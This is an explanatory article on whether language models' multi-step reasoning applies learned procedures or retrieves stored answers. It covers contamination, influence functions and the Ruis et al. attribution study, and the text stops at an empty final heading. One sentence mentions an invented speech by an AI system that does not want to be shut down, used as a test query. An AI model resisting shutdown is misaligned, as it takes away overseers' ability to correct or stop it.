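# Procedural knowledge in language models: whether multi-step reasoning applies learned procedures or retrieves stored answers

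## Retrieving an answer and applying a procedure

Procedural knowledge in a language model is knowledge of how to carry out a kind of task, in a form the model can use on inputs it has never seen. Factual retrieval is answering by recalling a specific item stored in the model. When a model works through a problem in several steps and gets the right result, it may be applying a general method learned from many texts that use the method on other cases, or it may be recalling an answer that appeared in its training data, perhaps in pieces.

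Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of retrieval and of learned procedures in two Cohere models, and concluded that the models' mathematical reasoning was unlike retrieval. Their plain-language post about the study says they were testing a popular hypothesis called "approximate retrieval", in which a model recalls the answers to the intermediate steps and patches them together. A model that only recalls answers will fail wherever nobody has written the answer down, so its developers would need training text that covers every case, whereas a model that learns a method needs good demonstrations of it.

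### How a model acquires what it knows

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. What it learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. A model without a search tool can't look up documents, so it retains a page from training only through the changes that page made to its parameters.

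Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model with 501.3 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text. Only 13.7 trillion of those tokens are distinct, so the model saw much of the material more than once, including code, which it saw 2.3 times on average. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens for another current model, but token counts depend on how a developer splits text into tokens, and the same material would come to more than 15 trillion under several competing methods.

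Later training stages are smaller. Fine-tuning trains the model on a narrower set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Reflection AI also used an intermediate stage of about 950 billion tokens, weighted towards science and code, and finished with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. On a multi-step problem, a model usually writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before its final answer, sometimes because it has been prompted to think step by step.

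### A mountain and a slope

In one of their factual questions, Ruis and colleagues asked for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The smaller of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, answered Mount Everest, 29,029 feet. The height can't be worked out from the question, so the model will get it wrong unless its parameters store the figure.

One of the reasoning questions asks for the slope of the line through the points (93, 28) and (74, 47). The slope is the vertical change divided by the horizontal change, or (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) for points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Here it is (47 − 28)/(74 − 93) = 19/(−19) = −1, so the line drops one unit for every unit it moves to the right. Anyone who knows the formula can find the slope through any two points that are not on the same vertical line.

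A model could arrive at −1 in at least three ways. It might have stored the answer from a page in its training text that contained this exact question and its solution. It might have stored the intermediate results separately, with 47 − 28 = 19 coming from one page, 74 − 93 = −19 from another and the division from a third. Or it might have learned the general formula and do the arithmetic itself.

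The possibility that a model memorizes the steps of a calculation deserves to be taken seriously, because there are far fewer steps than whole answers. The slope questions in the Cohere study used coordinates between 0 and 100, which allow about 104 million ordered pairs of points. Millions remain after excluding vertical lines and fractional slopes, so a table of whole answers would be very large. A table of steps would need only 10,201 subtractions and at most about 40,000 divisions. Ruis and colleagues similarly concede that memorizing the steps is not unthinkable for arithmetic this simple, even though it would be a poor strategy for a subject with so much structure. They therefore counted an answer as present in the training text even when its steps appeared in separate documents.

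Reading a model's reasoning trace does not settle whether it retrieved an answer or applied a procedure. On this question, the 7-billion-parameter model computed both differences correctly, formed the ratio 19/−19 and reduced it to 1/−1. It then multiplied by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line" and wrote the result as −1. The method has no such step, and the multiplication should have given +1, though the final answer of −1 is correct. A half-learned procedure could produce this working, as could two remembered solutions badly joined.

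Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a model solving a mathematics or programming problem might be splicing together passages from its training text or combining stored knowledge in new ways. Any particular output could come from many processes, ranging from memorisation to creative problem solving.

### Why held-out tests no longer settle the matter

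The standard remedy in machine learning is to set some examples aside, train the model on the rest, and score it on the examples it never saw. If it does well on those, it cannot have been remembering them. This argument holds only if the test examples stayed out of the training data, and with trillions of tokens of training text, nobody can vouch for that any more. People post test questions on the web, discuss them, translate them and publish solutions, and developers then collect text from the web for training. The presence of test questions or their answers in the training data is called contamination.

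Developers filter test items out of pretraining data, mostly by matching text. They usually search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Reflection AI discarded a pretraining document if it contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any one test item. A rule like this catches copies, even within a long page, but is much worse at catching paraphrases.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that slight rewording can hide a test question from a search for copied text. One item in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and the three go into a "morning meal". The arithmetic and the answer, $18,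 are unchanged, but a search for shared ten-word sequences finds no match. After training on a reworded version of the whole GSM8K test, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved from 28.7% to 95.3% on the original. That result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what ordinary training does.

Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, provides better evidence about ordinary training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text for "semantic duplicates", items that match a test question in substance but not in wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed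 more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the training item poses a more general problem. By that standard, a page of code that computes the slope between any two points is a duplicate of the question about (93, 28) and (74, 47). A model would also learn the procedure from such a page. Contamination in this broad sense overlaps with teaching, and developers now do much of that teaching deliberately. For competition programming, Reflection AI generated new problems with structures similar to existing ones and reused the reference solutions or explanations of the method. It also screened the source problems for paraphrases of test items by checking whether a training solution would solve the test task with only mechanical changes.

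The same study of Olmo 3 found a case that falls between retrieving answers and learning a general method. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. The score on a separate test of detective puzzles did not change. They call this shallow generalisation, because what the model learned carried over to new items of the same test but apparently no further. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles both before and after fine-tuning, so that result is weak evidence that nothing transferred. For the Python exercises, the gains did extend to a related coding test, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

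Even if a test's questions do not appear word for word in a model's training data, a good score could therefore come from recalling a paraphrase, applying a method that works only on one style of question, or applying a method that works broadly.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Another approach is to examine the training text. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate roughly how much each document contributed to a particular answer. Retrieving an answer and applying a procedure should produce different patterns of influence, and Ruis and colleagues describe the two extremes.

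If the model retrieves stored answers, a few specific documents should strongly influence its answer and most others should have almost no influence. The influential documents should contain the answer or, for a multi-step problem, the answers to the steps. They should also change with the question. A page that gives the height of Everest would not help the model name the capital of Belgium, and a page that works out the slope through (93, 28) and (74, 47) would not help it find the slope through a different pair of points.

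If the model applies a learned procedure, the influential documents should contain the method, whether as a formula in a textbook, a few lines of code or an exercise worked with other numbers. They need not contain the answer. Many such documents should each contribute a little, and the same ones should contribute to every slope question.

The prediction about concentration looks weakest, because a retrieved fact may also rest on many documents that each contribute a small share. Many pages give the height of Everest, for example. The prediction about content is better, provided somebody checks that the searched text contains the answers. If it doesn't, their absence from the influential documents is weak evidence against retrieval.

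When the same document helps a model answer many questions, that is probably the strongest sign of a procedure, but it too can have other explanations. Slope questions tend to look alike, so a document might matter to all of them because of its layout. A page containing 47 − 28 = 19 would also help with every question that needs that subtraction, even if the model only retrieves the result. Stored sums are a much less plausible explanation when a document helps equally with questions that have no numbers in common.

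Retrieval and procedure are the ends of a range, and a single answer can draw on both. People do long multiplication by following a method for the layout and recalling the digits from memorised tables. A model could likewise apply the slope formula to differences it remembers. It could also retrieve the answer to a question that occurs hundreds of times in its training text and work out the answer to one that never occurs there. Ruis and colleagues accept that a model can overfit to contaminated data that appears often enough. They claim that reasoning from procedures appears possible in principle, not that models always reason that way.

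Five kinds of research provide evidence on where models fall in this range. Attribution studies trace answers back to training documents, and other work tests whether this tracing finds the documents that actually affected the answers. Training experiments supply a procedure and check whether the model uses it. Some researchers study the model's parameters and the circuits they form, and others alter problems to see when performance holds up and when it drops.

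## How influence functions trace an answer to training documents

In principle, researchers could measure how much one training document contributed to a model's answer by deleting the document from the training data and training the model again from scratch. They would then compare the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to that answer for the same prompt. A lower probability after retraining would mean the document had supported the answer, while a higher one would mean it had worked against it.

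Ruis and colleagues wanted this information for five million documents, which would have required five million pretraining runs for each of their two models. An influence function instead estimates the outcome from the existing trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. The calculation required so much computation that it was limited to fairly small networks, the largest being image models with 300 million parameters, until Grosse and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion.

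### From deleting a document to reweighting it

Deleting a document is all or nothing, and calculus needs something gradual. Training searches for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over N documents, where the loss on a document measures how badly the model predicts its tokens. Suppose one document d gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε × L(d)

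where L(d) is the loss on d. At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = 1/N the document counts twice, and at ε = −1/N its share of the average cancels out, as if somebody had deleted it. The influence function takes the rate at which the best parameters change with ε at zero, and extends that rate in a straight line as far as −1/N.

To find the rate, start from the fact that at the best parameters the gradient of the whole expression is zero. (A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. If it were not zero, a small change would reduce the loss further.) So

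∇(average loss) + ε ∇L(d) = 0

As ε moves away from zero, the second term upsets this balance, and the parameters must shift until the first term cancels it again. How fast the first term changes as the parameters shift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Balance therefore requires H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(d) = 0, which gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

This is the change in the parameters, but the question was about the answer. Let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

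df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

and this is the influence score of document d for the query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the same expression starting from deletion, which reverses the sign and brings in a factor of 1/N. The factor is the same for every document, so it makes no difference to their ranking.

The score has three parts. The document gradient, with its minus sign, is the direction in which more training on the document would push the parameters. The query gradient ∇f is the direction that would make the answer more likely. Multiplying the two would show only whether these directions agree, so the score puts the inverse Hessian between them to account for how tightly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. A single document can move the parameters far where the loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply, because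 even a small shift there would worsen the model's predictions on many other documents.

Dividing by the curvature can reverse a ranking of documents. In a model with two parameters that matter equally to the answer, document A might push on the first with strength 10 and document B on the second with strength 1. Judged by the pushes alone, A has ten times the effect of B. But if the curvature is 100 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, A's shift is proportional to 10/100 = 0.1 and B's to 1/0.1 = 10, so B has a hundred times the influence of A.

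### A worked example with four numbers

The simplest test of this uses a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. With the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x, the best value of θ is the mean, 3. The gradient of each loss is θ − x, which is −3 for the number 6. The second derivative is 1, so H = 1 and dθ/dε = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/4, so the predicted shift in θ is −0.75. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2, so the actual shift is −1.

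A query at x = 2 has a loss of 0.5 at θ = 3, where the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The predicted change in the query's loss is therefore 1 × −0.75 = −0.75. The actual change is −0.5, from 0.5 to 0. The predicted change would make the loss −0.25, which is impossible for a squared error.

The estimate has two errors, which act in opposite directions. The predicted shift in θ is too small because the Hessian includes the 6, which the refit leaves out. With only three of the four terms left, the curvature is 0.75, not 1, so the same push moves θ by a full unit. The formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line, which makes the predicted drop in loss too large. The loss's gradient is 1 at θ = 3 but falls to 0 by θ = 2, so each further bit of the shift reduces the loss by less than the formula assumes. Both errors become small when one example is a tiny part of the data. For a mean of N numbers,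 the predicted shift is (N − 1)/N of the real one, which is 75% here and almost 100% for a few million numbers.

The same calculation for each of the four numbers gives the following results for the query at 2.

| Number removed | Predicted shift in θ | Real shift in θ | Predicted change in query loss | Real change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
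| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

The sizes are off but the order is right, and attribution studies rely heavily on the order. The table also shows that 1 helps the query at 2 the most, even more than the exact match, because 1 pulls θ down harder. Influence therefore differs from resemblance, and a document that contains the answer word for word may not rank first.

The derivation fits a language model less well than it fits a mean, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings may do equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a closely related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant called damping so that no direction is completely flat. The score then estimates the effect of a small adjustment around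 the trained parameters rather than of full retraining.

### Reaching billions of parameters

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries. This matrix is too large to store or invert, so the method depends on a series of approximations.

These models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters and where earlier work had located factual knowledge. Ruis and colleagues did the same. Leaving out attention matters for a study of reasoning because other research places some forms of reasoning there, and the influence scores miss anything a document taught the model in those layers.

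Next, treating the layers as independent reduces the Hessian to a separate block for each weight matrix, but even one block is too big. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) avoids building the full block by using the structure of the gradient. At any one token, the gradient for the weight that connects an input to an output is the activity of the input multiplied by the gradient at the output. If these two vary independently, two much smaller matrices describe the block. One describes how the inputs vary together and has a million entries, and the other does the same for the output gradients and has 16 million. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the block.

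The independence assumption simplifies the calculation, but it isn't true. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one from sampled gradients, which requires one extra number per weight. This also helps account for related tokens within a document, because Grosse and colleagues make the new estimates from whole-document gradients, which sum over all the tokens. Ruis and colleagues still needed about 70 billion numbers to describe the curvature of their 7-billion-parameter model and about 320 billion for their 35-billion-parameter model, estimated from 100,000 documents.

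Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, using direct optimisation to compute the small adjustment that EK-FAC is meant to approximate. On every task, EK-FAC matched this adjustment better than a plain product of gradients did. It was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older method that can need thousands of steps for every query, and far faster. These results show that EK-FAC approximates the adjustment well, but not that the adjustment is the right thing to measure.

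Once the Hessian has been handled, the document gradients require the most compute. The inverse Hessian can be applied once to the query gradient, and the result multiplied by each document gradient. But computing a gradient for every document in the training data takes about as much compute as pretraining, so repeating this for every query would be impractical. Grosse and colleagues therefore hold many query gradients in memory at once, compute each document's gradient once, and score it against all of them.

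The query gradients must be compressed to fit in memory, since each one is as large as all the feed-forward layers together. A low-rank approximation stores a matrix as a combination of a few simple patterns. With 32 patterns, a matrix of 4 million entries shrinks to 160,000 numbers, and Grosse and colleagues found that the error in the scores was negligible. Ruis and colleagues used a faster version of this compression and also simplified the curvature matrices by cutting them into blocks. On a small model with 124 million parameters, their scores still correlated at 0.93 with those from a fuller calculation.

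Even so, neither team could score all of the training data. Ruis and colleagues drew six documents from every training batch, for a total of five million documents of 512 tokens each. Grosse and colleagues tried a keyword search to pick 10,000 promising documents for each query. This takes little compute, but it favours documents that share words with the query and would tend to miss a page that teaches the right method with different words and numbers. For most of their experiments, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences.

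### Making scores comparable

On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the answer by 1, multiplying its probability by e (about 2.7). An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so raw scores are hard to compare between a four-word fact and a page of reasoning.

Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the information content of the answer, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a document has a score of 0.1 for an answer that contains 5 nats, its influence is 0.02 per nat. The same score for a reasoning trace of 50 nats gives 0.002 per nat. Researchers can then compare how much the model relies on a document per unit of information it produces, across answers of different lengths.

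Scores also need a correction for the document, because some documents have large gradients whatever the query and can rank highly for many queries they have little to do with. Dividing the score by the norm, or length, of the document's gradient removes this advantage, so the score depends on the gradient's direction but not its length. Ruis and colleagues did this when they read the top documents for each query, but not when they measured total influence.

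Normalising gradients can overcorrect. Sindlinger and colleagues, who also normalise them, found that about 22% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for factual queries to a model trained on Wikipedia had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name a lot of weight when the text around it is very short.

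### Gradient similarity and TrackStar

A cheaper approach is to leave out the Hessian. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the course of training. Each time the model trains on a document, the parameters move against the document's gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the query by η times the product of the query gradient and the document gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues write the TracIn score as the sum of these products over every step at which the model saw the document:

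TracIn = Σ η × (query gradient · document gradient)

The full sum needs saved copies of the model from throughout training. Researchers who have only the final model, and assume a constant learning rate, can compute only a single product of two gradients. This measure, called gradient similarity, amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. For the mean of four numbers, the replacement would change nothing because the Hessian is already 1. In the example with two parameters, it would rank document A above document B, even though B has a hundred times the influence.

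Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, proposed an intermediate method called TrackStar. For each document, they compute the gradient with respect to nearly all the model's parameters, including attention, and divide each entry by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded. A random projection then compresses the billions of entries to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. A second correction, based on how the compressed gradients vary together, replaces the Hessian. Finally, they scale each gradient to length 1 so that only its direction matters.

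TrackStar's compression does not depend on the query, so researchers can store the results and reuse them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the index covers all 365 million passages of the training text, about 160 billion tokens, and takes up 87 terabytes. A new query then needs only one new gradient and a search of the index, whereas with the method of Grosse and colleagues, new queries require another pass over the documents. Because TrackStar covers all the training text, it can better support a claim that no influential document contains a given answer than a method that searches only a sample, which could miss such a document.

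Scaling gradients to length 1 helped most. Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that state a given fact, and scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. Plain gradient products scored 0.064. Scaling alone raised the score to 0.266, and the full method reached 0.365. In their comparison on smaller models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC did best for grammar and TrackStar for facts, and that gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

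TrackStar's approximation of the Hessian is designed to give less weight to whatever the gradients of all the queries have in common, so that documents do not score highly just because they resemble the wording of the test. This is sensible when the questions are about different facts, but it would need care in a study of procedures. With twenty questions about the slope of a line, the common part includes the formula, so the correction could lower the scores of documents that teach it.

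Like the four numbers, the experiments with TrackStar indicate that the passages that best support a fact for a human reader are often not the ones that influence the model most. In the full training text, a keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on each of the top passages, those from TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and those from the keyword search by only 0.83%. Some of the influential passages merely mentioned the answer or a similar name, which made the model more likely to produce the answer.

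### Influence in models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple facts, word problems, code and role-play.

For most queries, the highest scores followed a power law. The share of documents above a given score falls in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so extreme scores are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Sampling is therefore risky, because a larger search can always find a document that outweighs everything found so far.

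However, no single document dominated. Among the eight queries plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The answers contained far more than one nat of information, so the model must have learned them from many documents together. The power law fitted both a plain fact (that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen) and an invented speech by an AI system that does not want to be shut down, so the general shape of the distribution does not distinguish recall from anything more abstract.

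To check whether the method can detect recall at all, they tested six famous quotations that the model could complete from memory. The top sequences always contained the exact text. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, though, the highest-scoring document scored only 0.009. This is probably because the influence is spread over many pages, as with the height of Everest, and because the model was already close to certain of the line. The evidence of recall was instead that the top 100 documents all had nearly the same words.

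The clearest pattern was that larger models drew on documents with a more abstract connection to the query. In one word problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, one influential document was a legal text about the clips that hold up a lift. For the largest, the two most influential documents did not contain Natalia's total of 72. The first worked through a trigonometry problem, and the second explained a puzzle about average numbers of friends by adding and dividing small numbers.

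Code showed the same change. Grosse and colleagues gave the models part of a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, with the variable names replaced by single letters. The smallest model's top document repeated the letters A, B and C. The largest model's top documents included a binary search in another programming language, with ordinary variable names. This looks very much like a procedure carried over from one text to another. But the researchers chose this document, which ranked third, because it was interesting, and they had set aside documents whose influence came from only a few tokens. Such examples show that abstract connections occur in the larger models, but not how often.

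A test with translated queries is less open to that objection. The ten most influential English sequences for two queries were scored again after the queries were translated into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, their influence nearly vanished. It grew steadily with model size, so the larger models must have learned something from the English text that did not depend on the English words.

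Even for the largest model, a text's influence was surprisingly sensitive to the order of its parts. A sentence that names the first president of an invented republic had a strong influence on a query only if the office came before the name, as in the query. With the name first, the sentence had no more influence than the name alone. The same was true of translation. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages in a text that gave English sentences followed by Mandarin ones, its influence score for an English-to-Mandarin query fell from 0.116 to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. Examples of translation in one direction apparently contributed little to skill in the other. They caution that this is a finding about influence functions, which may miss changes that build up over training.

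EK-FAC treats layers separately, so each influence score can be split into contributions from different layers. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread evenly across the network. It was concentrated in the upper layers, nearest the output, for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for the word problem, the binary search and translation. This comparison uses only a handful of queries, but it suggests that the largest model learned to recall facts and to work through problems in partly different layers.

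## The study of two Cohere models

Grosse and colleagues looked closely at a few queries of each kind, which was enough to show that influential documents could have an abstract connection to a problem, but not enough to compare reasoning with recall. Ruis and colleagues used the same method on sets of similar questions, so they could check whether a document that helped with one slope problem also helped with the others. They recall in their post that Laura Ruis began the project expecting the models to rely on stored answers to the steps, but found the opposite. They presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

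### Models, questions and documents

The two models, with 7 billion (7B) and 35 billion (35B) parameters, belong to Cohere's Command R series and share the same pretraining data. Each has a base version, straight from pretraining, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned version wrote the answers and supplied the query gradients, because a base model is much worse at doing what a prompt asks. The base version supplied the document gradients and the Hessian. To combine the two versions, Ruis and colleagues assumed that the curvature of the fine-tuning stage was the identity matrix, so that fine-tuning needs no correction of its own.

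Each model answered 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 control questions. Memory limited the number of questions because it had to hold all the query gradients.

To choose the reasoning tasks, the researchers gave each model 100 questions of each type, told it to think step by step, and kept the types it got right at least 80% of the time. The 7B model reached this threshold on two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, with numbers up to 20. The 35B model reached it on linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both reached it on slopes, so they received the same 20 slope questions, and each received 20 more of its own type. No question had a fractional answer. The equations also needed a positive solution, and the unknown had to be x, because the 35B model's accuracy fell below the threshold with other letters. A general method would work equally well for y, so the model's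 ability on this task was already narrow.

The factual questions were chosen so that each model got half of its set right and half wrong. Sixteen of the questions were the same for both models. Many of the 35B model's other questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

The control questions look like the others but have the answer in the prompt. One says that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is called Wirtu and is 29,029 feet tall, then asks for the name and height of Zog's largest mountain. Another states that the slope of a line is −22 and asks for the slope. The model has to read the prompt, but it doesn't have to recall a fact or calculate anything.

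Ruis and colleagues gave two models 100 questions each and computed the influence of five million documents on every answer, for a total of one billion scores. Each score estimates a document's effect on the probability of the whole answer, including the reasoning trace. Because this is not the same as the effect on accuracy, they also ran retraining checks on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and RACE.

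### Documents that affect many questions

If a page on the slope formula helps a model with one slope question, it should help with the other nineteen. To test this, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores for pairs of questions across all five million documents. A correlation of 1 means the scores for the two questions rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means a document's score for one question does not help predict its score for the other.

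For the 7B model, the slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with one another. The factual questions averaged 0.06, and 0.03 for the 35B model. The control question about the slope of −22 averaged only 0.05 with the 7B model's slope questions, even though the model's answer to it defines slope as the change in y divided by the change in x. Sharing a subject and a definition was evidently not enough to produce a high correlation.

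Ruis and colleagues describe the correlations between questions on the same task as strongly significant, but with five million documents almost any correlation would be. The standard error is about 1/√5,000,000, or 0.0004, so even the control question's correlation of 0.05 is more than a hundred standard errors from zero. The size of a correlation is more informative, but it needs a benchmark to compare against. For each task, Ruis and colleagues used the highest correlation between one of its questions and any question of another kind, and counted how many of the 190 pairs among the task's twenty questions exceeded it.

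| Task | Model | Pairs above the benchmark, out of 190 | Highest correlation within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 | 0.95 |

The benchmark for the 35B model's slope questions was 0.30. Most slope pairs passed, even though a single unusual pair can set a demanding benchmark for the whole task. Most linear-equation pairs failed the test, with an average correlation of 0.16, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features can explain most of that correlation. They connect this result with the model's weaker command of equations. The evidence for procedures is therefore good for slopes, mixed for arithmetic and poor for linear equations.

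Layout affects the correlations even for slope questions. In one pair from the 35B model, the two answers were identical except for the numbers, and the correlation was 0.89. In a pair from the 7B model, both answers had the same last step, −22/1, and the same result, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was only 0.55. The comparison is loose because the pairs come from different models, but if stored results were driving the scores, the pair with numbers in common should have had the higher correlation. The slope formula does not depend on line breaks, so a shared formula does not explain the gap either.

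The control questions show roughly how much correlation layout alone can produce. Their highest correlation was 0.38, between a question that says there are 21 kids in a bus and asks how many there are, and one that does the same with 132 marbles in a jar. Procedure could account for much of the gap between 0.38 and 0.89. However, the controls may understate the effect of shared wording, because the answers to these two questions are one sentence long, whereas an answer about a slope has several lines of fixed wording.

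The way the score works is another reason to suspect this. The query gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the answer, and a token adds little to it if the model was already almost certain of it. A model that subtracts reliably will be nearly certain that 19 comes after "47 − 28 =", but it could have begun its explanation in many ways. The score may therefore reflect how the model explains slopes more than how it calculates them. A score for the whole answer can't separate the two, which also overlap, since a line that sets out the formula belongs to both the explanation and the method.

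The correlations also appear only between questions of the same task. A slope question takes two subtractions and a division, and an equation such as 5x + 21 = 91 takes one subtraction and a division. Yet documents that helped the 35B model with one kind of question did not tend to help it with the other. General skill at subtraction was apparently a small part of what the shared documents contributed.

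The two models drew on almost entirely different documents. For the 36 questions that both models answered, their scores had an average correlation of 0.02, or 0.03 for the slope questions alone. The highest correlation was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues infer that the 35B model relies on very different parts of the training data from the smaller model.

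Another possibility is that the ranking of individual documents depends heavily on the details of a training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models on arithmetic and ranked blocks of the training text with a related method. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks barely correlated with the old ones (−0.01 to 0.09). The kinds of text at the extremes of the ranking stayed the same, though, so conclusions about kinds of document are safer than conclusions about particular documents. There is a hint of the same pattern in the Cohere study, where both models drew on pages that show how to calculate a slope when answering slope questions, and six such pages ranked in the top 100 for both.

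### How much each document contributes

Ruis and colleagues measured how strongly the models depended on particular documents by adding up the scores per nat from the top of the ranking. At every cutoff, the total was usually lower for reasoning questions than for factual ones, and it varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones. Both differences were larger in the 35B model.

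The researchers infer that the models rely less on any single document when reasoning than when recalling a fact, and draw on a more general set of documents. For a fact, whether the sample includes a highly influential document depends more on chance.

The control questions show that high influence per nat is not a reliable sign of retrieval. Documents had a higher and more variable influence on the answers to these questions than on the reasoning traces, much as they did for facts. But the answers to the control questions are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to retrieve them from its parameters.

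Length may explain part of the difference, since the factual and control answers tend to be short and the reasoning traces long. Suppose a model recalls a fact containing 5 nats, and one document has a score of 0.3 for it, or 0.06 per nat. If the model then answers a three-step problem by recalling three such facts from three different documents, each document still has a score of 0.3, but the answer contains 15 nats, so each document's influence is only 0.02 per nat. Recalling the steps separately would therefore also produce low scores for individual documents. This explains low scores at a given rank better than low totals, because the three documents' influence still adds up to 0.06 per nat.

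The lower variation may simply reflect the choice of questions. The 20 slope questions differ only in their numbers, while the factual questions cover unrelated topics, such as housefly larvae and the villain of *Othello*.

On the questions the two models shared, the scores of the top 50,000 documents were on average 1.9 times as high for the 35B model as for the 7B model when the question was factual, and 1.3 times as high when it required reasoning. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model learns more from the same text, mainly about facts.

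When the 35B model answered correctly, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The simple prediction is the opposite, because if retrieval depends on a few documents, influence should fall off more steeply down the ranking for facts. Ruis and colleagues fitted a power law to the top 500 documents for each question, in which influence is proportional to the rank raised to a negative exponent. The average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts, which means that the document ranked 100th has 19% of the influence of the document ranked first for reasoning and 23% for facts. The 7B model showed a smaller difference in the same direction on the questions it got right, but none over all its questions.

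Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times before it remembers it, which would spread the influence over many pages. Noise could also be responsible. Influence fell most steeply for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), whose top document was about the visibility of a lunar eclipse from a Pacific island in December 1946. Seemingly irrelevant documents also appeared more often in the 35B model's rankings than in the 7B model's. But they point out that noise should affect facts and slopes equally, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. In any case, the concentration of influence does little here to distinguish retrieval from procedure.

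### Where the answers turned up

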